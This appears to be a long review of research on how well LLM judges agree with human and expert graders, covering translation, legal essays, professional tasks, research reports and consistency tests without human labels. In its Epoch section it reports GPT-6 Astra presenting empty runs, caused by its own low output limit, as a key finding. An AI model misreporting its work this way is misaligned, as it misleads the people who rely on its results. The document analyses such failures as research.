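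Where people preferred one translation, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 65.3% of the time for English and 70.1% for Russian when it judged translations on separate criteria. With a single overall verdict, it agreed 64.3% and 66.7% of the time. Separate criteria therefore made little difference for English, though developers can use the criteria to see why a translation lost. The translation system ALMA-13B-R ranked near the top on a trained grader but second from last on faithfulness.

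Gao and colleagues called a pair easy if all three annotators agreed and hard if only two did. The table gives the average percentage agreement of seven LLM graders with the majority of annotators on the English–Chinese pairs.

| Criterion | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 57.6 | 43.4 |
| Fluency | 68.2 | 56.6 |
| Consistency of style | 63.8 | 57.3 |

Part of the fall must come from the labels, because a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence of which translation is better. The graders were also unreliable. Swapping the order of the translations changed about a third of their verdicts on each criterion, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 favoured translations from their own model families more than people did.

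The graders in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and order may affect newer ones less. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant effect of order with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Showing these graders two translations together improved their rankings for accuracy and fluency but didn't help them find errors.

### Flawless or merely good: WMT26

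For its 2026 competition, which covers 21 language pairs, WMT replaced references written from scratch with corrected machine translations or synthetic references (WMT, 2026). Annotators see three translations side by side, mark the errors and score each translation from 0 to 100.

In a new WMT subtask, graders must identify which passages are free of errors without using reference translations. WMT counts a passage as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the annotator has marked no errors. This comes close to testing whether a grader can tell flawless output from merely good output, although many of the faulty passages will have obvious errors.

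The organisers measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FP are the numbers of error-free and faulty passages that the grader accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of faulty and error-free passages that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 20 of 100 passages are error-free. A grader that rejects every passage is 80% accurate but has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0. A grader that accepts 15 of the 20 error-free passages and 10 of the 80 faulty ones is 85% accurate and has a coefficient of 0.58.

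Two teams describe their graders in papers written before the organisers released the human scores, so the papers show how the graders behave but not whether they can detect flawless passages.

In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each passage, then converted the scores into yes-or-no labels. The right cut-off depends on how strict the annotators are, and the team had no earlier data to learn this from because the side-by-side method was new. They therefore chose a prompt whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt did slightly better at its best cut-off.

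*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes the second grader, which checks accuracy, fluency and consistency separately. It ranked human-corrected machine translations first or second in all six language pairs that included them. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of only 13. The corrected versions may be better, or the grader may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the source.

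WMT26 has human scores for translations that graders helped select. Ten of its language pairs had no human references, so *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built substitute references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, and three reference-free graders scored up to 26 candidate translations of each document. The graders' scores correlated strongly with one another, at 0.79 to 0.87, but mainly because the graders agreed on which candidates were broken.

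Automated graders can miss that a translation is in the wrong language. The first selection method picked 145 such documents, including fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, so the researchers had to add a language check. When the final method picked a frontier model's translation, people rated it about as highly as the strongest systems in the competition, but their ratings were up to 17 points lower when it picked another candidate.

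Kanojia and colleagues also examined the translation that people had rated highest for each of 1,409 WMT25 passages. These translations had an average human score of 94. The correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. The human scores fall in a narrow range, which would lower any grader's correlation. MetricX-24's lead may also come partly from differences between languages, since its average scores were poor for Icelandic and Estonian, the languages with the lowest human scores. The test compares the best translations of different passages, so it doesn't show whether a grader could choose between two excellent translations of the same passage.

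### Do graders now match human annotators?

Popov and colleagues claim that their best graders find errors as well as experts do. They collected 600 translations from English into Russian, two for each of 300 passages, and three professional linguists annotated each one. To measure how well experts agree, they compared one linguist's annotations with those of the other two. They tested everyone else, including trained assessors, WMT's own annotators and LLMs, against the same two linguists. The graders saw two worked examples that several experts had agreed on.

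In the table, recall is the percentage of the errors an expert marked that the annotator or grader also marked. Precision is the percentage of the annotator's or grader's marks that matched an expert's. The last column shows how often the annotator or grader ranked two translations in the same order as the expert's MQM score did.

| Annotator or grader | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
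| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Trained assessor, side by side | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| WMT annotator | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| Three LLMs combined | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The combined grader found more of the errors each expert marked than another expert did, with about the same precision. It was six points behind the experts at ordering translations, although it matched them when ranking accuracy and fluency separately. That gap is uncertain because there were only 300 pairs.

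Popov and colleagues chose their prompts and models using results on these same translations, which tends to inflate the scores. But the combined grader also located errors better than a second annotator on two older MQM collections, English–German (39.7% against 35.7%) and Chinese–English (49.9% against 42.9%). I think this is fairly good evidence that LLMs can match a trained person at finding errors in widely spoken languages.

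This is much weaker evidence that automated graders surpass experts. Two experts agree on fewer than half of the errors, and a grader can exceed the rate at which humans agree with each other without detecting anything that people miss, as with GPT-4 on MT-Bench.

The comparison also shows why agreement with WMT's annotators is weak evidence of a grader's accuracy. They marked only 12% of the errors that experts marked, and 27% of the severe ones. When Popov and colleagues tested the combined grader on WMT25's English–Chinese annotations, only 9% of its marks matched the annotator's, compared with 46% that matched the Russian experts'. The languages and methods differ, but some of the unmatched marks are probably real errors that the annotator missed. A flawed benchmark can therefore understate a grader's accuracy as well as overstate it, and incomplete annotation may partly explain the low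 WMT25 scores for locating errors.

Experts could settle this by checking each disputed error. Popov and colleagues gave annotators the grader's reports but measured only how the annotators revised their work, not whether the revisions were correct. Experts are also expensive. Annotating 10,000 translations would cost about $49,000 with one expert, compared with $1,700 with the combined grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) examines a compromise that combines grader scores with a small number of human labels.

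Missed errors matter most for the new WMT26 subtask, because a passage can count as error-free if the annotator misses its errors. A grader that finds those errors would then lose credit for rejecting the passage. WMT26 displays translations side by side, which may reduce this problem. In Popov and colleagues' study, assessors marked 39% of the errors an expert had marked when they saw two translations together, and 32% when they saw one at a time.

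## Comparisons with expert judgement of professional and written work

Judging a legal essay or a research paper usually takes training in the subject as well as knowledge of the language, so some researchers ask specialists to set the standard for automated graders. Specialists notice faults that other raters miss, but their time is expensive and these studies tend to be small. Specialists also disagree with each other, sometimes about whether a piece of work is good or nearly worthless.

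### Bar examiners and an omitted provision

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three certified examiners and 26 LLM judges mark the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Every marker had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer. The examiners wrote the questions and model answers before anyone sat the exam, so no LLM could have seen them in training.

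Under the marking rules, an examiner first decides whether the essay reaches the right conclusion and then rates its reasoning. An essay with the right conclusion gets 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if acceptable, and 7 or 8 if good.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when markers disagree more than they would by chance. On two of the three questions, alpha was 0.75 both for the examiners and for a panel of three leading LLMs. On the third, the examiners' alpha was −0.34.

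That question concerned a company director's authority, and the answer depended on an exception that protects people who deal with the company in good faith. Three essays reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule. The marking rules don't specify how many marks to deduct for this omission. One examiner gave such essays 1 or 2 marks, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

Examiners gave one of these essays marks of 1, 7 and 8, an average of 5.3. Three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6, which is close to the average but doesn't match any examiner's mark. The LLM judges rated the reasoning as acceptable, while one examiner had found it unusable and two had found it good.

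The larger panel mostly leaned towards the lenient examiners rather than the middle. Over the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 judges gave marks in or near the range that Akarajaradwong and colleagues assigned to the lenient reading. Three judges gave marks between the strict and lenient readings, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner. However, the lenient range starts at 5, a point below the lowest mark the lenient examiners gave, so a judge that awards 5.5 counts as lenient even though its mark may be a compromise between the two readings.

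Agreement among the LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. Across all 15 essays, alpha was 0.77 for the three leading LLMs and 0.36 for the examiners. The LLMs were more consistent largely because none took the strict view. A developer who picks the judge that best matches the average examiner will tend to exclude the strict view too. There were only three examiners, so the majority was two people, and another panel might have had a strict majority.

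Eight of the LLMs also took the exam. They averaged 13.1 marks out of 30, which was within the range of marks of the 42 law students who took it but below the usual pass mark of 15. Their exam results didn't predict which examiner they would agree with as judges. On JudgeBench, solving and judging ability were closely related, but here the judges had the model answer, and the dispute was about how serious an omission was.

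LLM judges also often disagreed with the official committee that marks a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models this exam, which qualifies lawyers to rule on disputes over public contracts. The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part, which required a legal judgment. Because every written answer failed, the results are evidence of how well LLM judges recognise inadequate work, but they don't show how the judges would rank several good answers.

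### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks that professionals in many occupations designed to represent their work. Experts in each occupation compare a model's output with a professional's. OpenAI built an automated grader to predict the experts' choices. In OpenAI's 2025 paper on GDPval, the grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71%.

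The five-point gap makes the grader look closer to the experts than it probably is. As with the MT-Bench raters, a grader could agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. If the verdicts are simple two-way votes, the limit here is about 82.4%, the rate at which each expert picks the more popular output. To reach 66%, a grader has to pick that output only about 75% of the time:

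0.75 × 0.824 + 0.25 × 0.176 ≈ 0.66

By this estimate, the grader's choice differs from the experts' usual choice in about a quarter of the comparisons. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI does not treat the grader as "a full substitute for industry expert graders".

Grading GDPval outputs also gets harder as models improve. When models were clearly worse than professionals, a grader could usually be right by always choosing the professional's work. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 has since reached parity with industry experts on GDPval. At parity, always choosing the professional is right only about half the time, so an agreement rate measured on weaker models may not hold for newer ones.

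Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded model outputs by hand, using the standards they apply to human employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks taken from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

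Some of the faults would be hard to detect from the finished text. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader that read only the write-up would find a clear numerical result. To detect the mistake, it would have to examine the experiment's settings or investigate why so many runs were empty.

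Other faults were matters of judgement. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model crammed in too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. A grader using a checklist for correct data and labelled axes could give both charts full marks.

In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Epoch's graders scored Fable 17 points higher on these tasks. The exact gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks, but it still suggests that people who would use the models' work can see a noticeable difference between two models with similar benchmark results.

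The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, also uses human evaluators, who decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

### Expert and model versions of academic writing

Having experts grade every output is slow, so researchers sometimes assume that an expert's text is better and test whether graders prefer it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from good research papers and had a model write a replacement. Standard LLM judges preferred the model's version to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases.

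If the experts' sections really were better, random error can't explain this result. Let e be the share of pairs in which the expert's version is better, and let a be the probability that the judge picks the better version, whoever wrote it. Then

P(judge prefers the model's version) = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a

When e is above one half, this probability can exceed one half only if a is below one half, meaning the judge picks the worse version more often than the better one. For example, if the expert's version is better in 90% of pairs, a judge that prefers the model's version 63.5% of the time is right in about a third of the pairs.

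But a good judge could also produce the same 63.5% if the assumption is wrong. If the model's version is better in 70% of pairs, a judge that is right 84% of the time would also choose the model's version about 63.5% of the time. The preference rate alone therefore can't show whether the judge is inaccurate or the experts' versions are often worse than the model's.

The expert sections deserve some trust because their authors knew what happened in the experiments and had probably revised the text many times. A model writing a replacement has to infer the missing content from the rest of the paper, so it may produce a smooth section that omits an important detail or gets it wrong.

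On the other hand, specialists don't always prefer what other specialists write. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. Former journal editors preferred the AI-written reviews in a large majority of cases, and so did an AI judge. A researcher who assumed the human reviews were better would have marked the AI judge wrong in most of the cases where the editors agreed with it. This result shows that the assumption in *Aligning Autoresearch* needs checking, but doesn't overturn it, because a peer review is a different kind of text from a section of a paper and its writer usually spends less time on it.

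Li and colleagues also tuned rubrics on expert text, and the judges using them preferred the experts' versions. This shows that expert sections have features a judge can learn to recognise, but not that those features make the writing better, because the tuning rewarded a preference for expert text. Blind comparisons by specialists who had written neither version would be stronger evidence of quality.

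Another experiment in the same paper shows how work can pass an LLM judge's checks without being very good. A research agent, Muse Spark 1.1, designed benchmarks for testing other agents and revised them over ten rounds. The same model also judged each benchmark on validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. Some of its criticisms were sharp. For example, it identified that supporting files for one set of tasks leaked the answers, and that a source cited as a book chapter was a copy of a university's home page.

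When the agent worked without human direction, the benchmark it selected passed all five checks, but Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on it, so it is of little use for measuring progress. Opus scored 83.1% when the agent received a one-sentence instruction, and 65.9% when a researcher gave the agent detailed instructions and source material for a benchmark about replies to peer reviews.

The comparison is an imperfect test of the judge. The unaided result comes from one run of ten tasks in which the agent chose a different subject, and a hard benchmark isn't necessarily a good one. Difficulty was also scored separately, by letting models attempt the tasks. Still, the judge could identify specific defects, and its approval did not mean the benchmark was as useful as one a specialist had helped design.

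### Self-preference and real differences in quality

In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. This tendency, called self-preference, matters most when models grade each other on leaderboards or supply the reward in training, because a judge may then reward outputs that resemble its own.

An early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, had models score summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the score each model gave its own summary with the score it gave another writer's. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and another writer's a 2, the other writer's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text, which suggests one way a model could develop a preference for its own writing.

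A score below 0.5 could reflect either bias or a better summary from GPT-4. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* points out that most earlier work used subjective tasks, where either choice is defensible. Strong models write better answers, so they should often prefer their own. Researchers can separate bias from a real difference in quality in several ways.

One way to check a model judge for self-preference is to compare its choices with people's. If specialists prefer a model's output in 60% of pairs and the model itself prefers it in 80%, the extra 20 points need an explanation other than quality. Gao and colleagues used this approach in their translation study and found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 favoured their own model families more than human annotators did. Epoch's result is similar, because its staff judged which work was better independently of the model. The method's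 weakness is that people have biases too, and may prefer a familiar style.

Another way to test whether models favor their own outputs is to have two models judge the same pairs of answers, with one answer from each model. Suppose model A prefers its own answer in 70% of pairs, while model B prefers A's answer in 50%. Both judges graded the same answers, so a difference in quality can't explain the 20-point gap. But the comparison doesn't show which judge is biased, and the two models may only differ in what they value.

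Questions with checkable answers give a clearer test, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one has made an objective error. But the cause may be a misconception that affected both the answer and the judgement. A judge that wrongly treats 80 °C as the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres will probably accept that figure from any writer. To isolate self-preference, a researcher would also need to show the judge the same wrong answer in another model's words and see whether the judge rejects it more often.

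Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. A developer who switches to a stronger judge therefore can't assume that it will grade other models' work more fairly.

### Ranking research reports

Graders of long reports face difficulties besides self-preference, since the reports can run to thousands of words and cite dozens of sources. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 graders on reports written by AI research agents and models with web search. The graders saw two, three or four reports on the same question and had to pick the best or rank them all.

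The researchers tried to remove easy cases. Within each group, report lengths differed by no more than 10%, so a grader could not succeed by choosing the longest. Scores within a group differed by at most 10 points out of 100 for one source of questions and 30 for the other. The table shows, for some of the graders, the percentage of groups each got right, along with the rate for random guessing.

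| Grader | Better of two | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
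| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ranking reports is considerably harder than picking the best one, but much of the difference arises because a full ranking is correct only if every position is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best of three reports 91.3% of the time and ranked all three correctly 70.3% of the time. So when it found the best report, it ordered the other two correctly 77% of the time (70.3/91.3), compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for Qwen3. These rates are not far below most of the LLM judges' accuracy on pairs.

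The results are less consistent for groups of four reports, of which there are only 33. Gemini often found the best report but put the rest in the wrong order, while Qwen3 ranked all four correctly in 61% of groups. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate on pairs but much worse on larger groups, so a test on pairs alone would have overstated how well it could choose among several candidates.

Experts had less influence on the rankings treated as correct than these figures might suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini first scored the reports using detailed rubrics, some of which experts had designed. People who had doctorates or were studying for one then removed groups in which their assessment completely contradicted the automated one. The test therefore mainly measures whether a grader without the rubric can reproduce the ranking of an LLM judge that has it. Excluding these disagreements also makes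 the LLM judges look better. Gemini 2.5 Flash's high scores may partly reflect its similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For one source of questions, the researchers also kept only groups in which at least three of the four quality scores agreed with the overall ranking. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes many real choices, such as between a report with deeper analysis and one that is easier to read.

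Liu and colleagues examined the LLM judges' mistakes and found that some judges assessed the wrong qualities for the question. Others lacked the specialised or recent knowledge needed to evaluate a report's claims. Comparing reports worked better than scoring each one alone, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

### Cultural errors in fluent writing

Some errors are obvious only to people who know a place well. *JuICE* (2026) describes a story set in Bangladesh in which a character goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story presents jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Both details are plausible, and a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with them.

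The researchers collected 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of practical advice that three models had written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The 44 annotators were native speakers. Most had no training as critics, but they had the knowledge of local life that the task required. Two annotators and two LLM judges marked errors in each response. The annotators then reviewed the marks, and an error stayed in the final set only if every human reviewer accepted it.

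The table shows how well some LLM judges located these errors, in percent.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 58 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59 | 34 | 43 |

No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people had originally found. Judges were better at detecting wrong facts and straightforward language mistakes than errors of association or context, such as using a symbol with the wrong emotional weight, treating a local custom as a national one, or leaving out context that a local reader would consider essential. Errors that take this kind of interpretation to detect made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39.1% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% of those found by GPT-5.1, the two LLM annotators.

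People missed errors as well. The final set contains about seven errors per response, but the human annotators found only 2.26 on average. The LLM annotators must have found many of the others, which people recognised when shown them. Some reviewers may also have accepted a doubtful error because the explanation sounded convincing.

This way of building the set probably favours Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the two judges with the highest F1 scores. They are successors to the models that helped find the errors, and may detect the same kinds of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 had no predecessor among the annotators. If it marked a real error that the people and other models had missed, the test counted the mark as wrong.

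## Tests of graders that use no human labels

Experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so some researchers test graders without human judgements of the outputs. They can check whether a grader's verdict stays the same when the answers are reordered, whether its preferences form a consistent ranking, whether it gives the same output the same score each time, and whether other graders agree with it.

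If a grader prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, and this can be detected without knowing which answer is better. If it prefers A in both orders, it may still be wrong.

### How SAGE measures consistency

For the SAGE test, Feng and colleagues collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. One set came from six models of very different ability, and the other came from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in a set, in both orders, and may call a tie. A full run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with a cheap judge. Feng and colleagues estimate that human judges would take 100 days and cost about $82,000.

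SAGE has two measures. Instability is the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts conflict. The violation score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the verdicts to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C in pairs, and its verdicts never depend on which answer is shown first. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its instability is 0, but its preferences form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Reversing the last preference would give the ranking A, B, C. This would change two verdicts, one for each order, so the violation score is 2.

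Now suppose the judge prefers both A and B to C, but picks whichever of A and B is shown first. The verdicts conflict for one of the three pairs, so instability is 0.33. Changing one verdict is enough to produce a ranking, so the violation score is 1.

The two measures therefore overlap. Each pair with conflicting verdicts adds at least 1 to the violation score, and six answers make 15 pairs, so

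violation score ≥ 15 × instability

### Similar answers and inconsistent verdicts

The table gives Feng and colleagues' results for five of their 13 judges and for human raters. The last column applies the inequality above to the similar answers.

| Judge | Instability, varied answers | Instability, similar answers | Violation score, similar answers | Minimum due to conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
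| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 7.69 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| Human raters | 0.145 | 0.332 | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Feng and colleagues report that inconsistency rose by about 200%, roughly tripling, when all six answers came from one model. They also report that the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of hard cases. That fits Gemini's results, but GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on 44% of the similar pairs. A judge that picked a winner at random every time would contradict itself on 50%, and Llama did worse than that.

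The difficulty doesn't seem to come from Gemini 2.5 Flash's writing style. When Feng and colleagues replaced its answers with six from Qwen3-235B, their judge's instability barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.386. Part of the problem is that judges change their criteria between pairs. Instability was 16% lower when judges wrote one rubric per question and used it for all 15 pairs.

Conflicting pairs account for at least 90% of every model's violation score in the table. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rest of the score is only 0.33 per question, so at most about a third of the questions contained any other contradiction, such as a cycle. The judges' main fault was giving unstable verdicts on individual pairs, so the second measure adds little to the first.

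Some of this instability may be harmless. If two answers are almost equally good, a judge might call a tie in one order and a narrow win when the order is swapped. This counts as inconsistent, but a developer would lose little by following either verdict.

The human figures measure something different from the model figures, because the two orders of each pair always went to different people. Twenty graduate students compared answers to a sample of 50 questions. Their instability of 0.332 means that two people gave the same verdict on about 67% of the similar pairs, close to the 63% for MT-Bench. This shows that people disagree about similar answers, but not that one person would contradict herself a third of the time or that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better judge than a person.

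### A consistent grader can be wrong

Feng and colleagues checked SAGE against two labelled tests. Across the 13 judges, instability had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. The violation score's correlations were 0.79 and 0.88.

Part of this link is a matter of logic. If the answers to a question have a true ranking, the number of wrong verdicts can't be smaller than the number needed to make the verdicts fit some ranking. With 30 verdicts per question,

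error rate ≥ violation score / 30

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar answers, this gives an error rate of at least 13.6%. But this is only a lower bound, so a grader with a violation score of zero could have any error rate.

A grader that always prefers the longer answer would score zero on both of SAGE's measures, better than any judge Feng and colleagues tested. Given six answers of different lengths, from 50 to 300 words, it would pick the longer of every pair whichever is shown first, and its preferences would form a consistent ranking. If the 50-word answer correctly says that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres and the 300-word answer says 80 °C, the grader would rank the wrong answer first and the right one last.

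SAGE also can't distinguish a good reward model from a bad one, because a reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so its preferences can't form a cycle or depend on the order in which the answers are presented.

The correlations are high because the 13 judges are all general language models used to assess quality, and the stronger ones tend to be both steadier and more accurate. The judges also range widely in ability, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raises the correlations, as it does in rankings of very different models. 599 of SAGE's 650 questions have labels from RewardBench 2, so the second comparison largely reuses the same questions. I would use SAGE to reject an erratic judge, but not to choose between two steady ones.

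### Scores that conflict with comparisons

A judge can also contradict itself by scoring A above B and then choosing B when it compares them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts between scores and comparisons in 23.3% of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. That figure includes pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score and then preferred one, so the five-point scale must cause some of the conflicts by itself. In SAGE, GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its comparisons on 78% of the varied pairs but only 42% of the similar ones.

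Wang and colleagues also found that the judge's preferences didn't fit together in 15.2% of small groups of answers. Most of these cases involved ties, as when the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This needn't be a mistake. A judge that can't detect differences of less than half a point will produce this pattern if the three answers deserve 8.0, 7.7 and 7.4. Many of the ties were also artificial, because Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

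Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts to break ties and compute finer scores. It cut conflicts between scores and comparisons to 14.9% of pairs, and mutually inconsistent preferences to 4.4% of groups. Accuracy on answers with human-checked labels also rose by 1 to 7 points, depending on the model, so at least some of the extra consistency reflected better judgement.

### An item-response diagnosis

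Exam boards use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to judges, with the outputs in place of students and versions of the judge's prompt in place of questions. Each judge rated the same outputs under four prompts: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model assumes that output j has a hidden quality θ_j, and that under prompt p the judge gives it a rating of at least k with probability

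P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here β_pk is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher, and α_p measures how sharply the judge separates outputs above that quality from those below it. With α_p = 2 and β_pk = 0.5, an output of quality 1 has a 73% chance of being rated k or higher, and an output of quality 0 has a 27% chance.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures that need no human ratings:

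- Prompt consistency is based on how much the hidden quality varies among outputs with the same rating. The measure is the standard deviation of this spread across the four prompts, divided by its mean, and should be at most 0.10.
- Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. It should be at least 0.70.

None of the seven models met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but not for their coherence, where its prompt consistency was 0.29. For fluency, prompt consistency was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. These values are rough because they are based on only four prompts.

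The judges of generated images had the highest marginal reliability in the study, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings. The method infers the hidden quality entirely from the judge's own ratings, so that quality is whatever the judge consistently rewards. If a grader consistently preferred long answers, the hidden quality would be length. The image judges failed the test of prompt consistency, so the full procedure would have rejected them, but not for disagreeing with people.

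### Screening judges for a dental coach

Label-free checks can still save experts' time by removing bad candidates early. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that coaches dental hygiene students. Two small language models, each trained on three amounts of data, wrote 1,200 responses, and five judges scored them on seven qualities, including correctness and safety. Three of the judges could run on a university's own hardware, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial.

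The researchers first looked for missing or unusable scores. They then compared each local judge's ranking of the responses with the commercial judges' rankings, and kept a local judge if, on at least four qualities, it agreed with the commercial judges about as well as they agreed with each other. They also checked whether judges favoured their own model family and whether the choice of coach depended on the choice of judge. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each passed the comparison on six qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B passed on one.

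The standard was fairly low, since the commercial judges' rankings correlated at only 0.34 for safety and 0.58 for correctness. A local judge also passed whenever the data couldn't rule out equal agreement, so passing was easier when the estimate was less certain. On relevance, Gemma's correlation was 0.16 below the standard, but it passed because the margin of error on that difference just reached zero.

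The screening did reveal faults that average scores would have hidden. One coach produced 35 responses that ran to the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Granite gave these almost the same relevance score as normal responses (0.98 against 0.99), and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete. GPT-6.1 Sol also reported invented claims in 39% of the final Qwen coach's responses, while the other judges reported them in 5% to 20%.

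When only one of five judges objects like this, that judge may be wrong, or it may have found a problem the other four missed. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong, and propose a final stage in which experts grade the responses. No expert has graded them yet, and a language model wrote both the training data and the reference answers.

### Scoring a review by what it reveals about another

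Agreement can be useful even without a trusted judge. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, score a peer review by how much it helps to predict another person's review of the same paper. The other review doesn't have to be especially good. If x is the review under test and y is the other one, the score is

log P(y | x) − log P(y)

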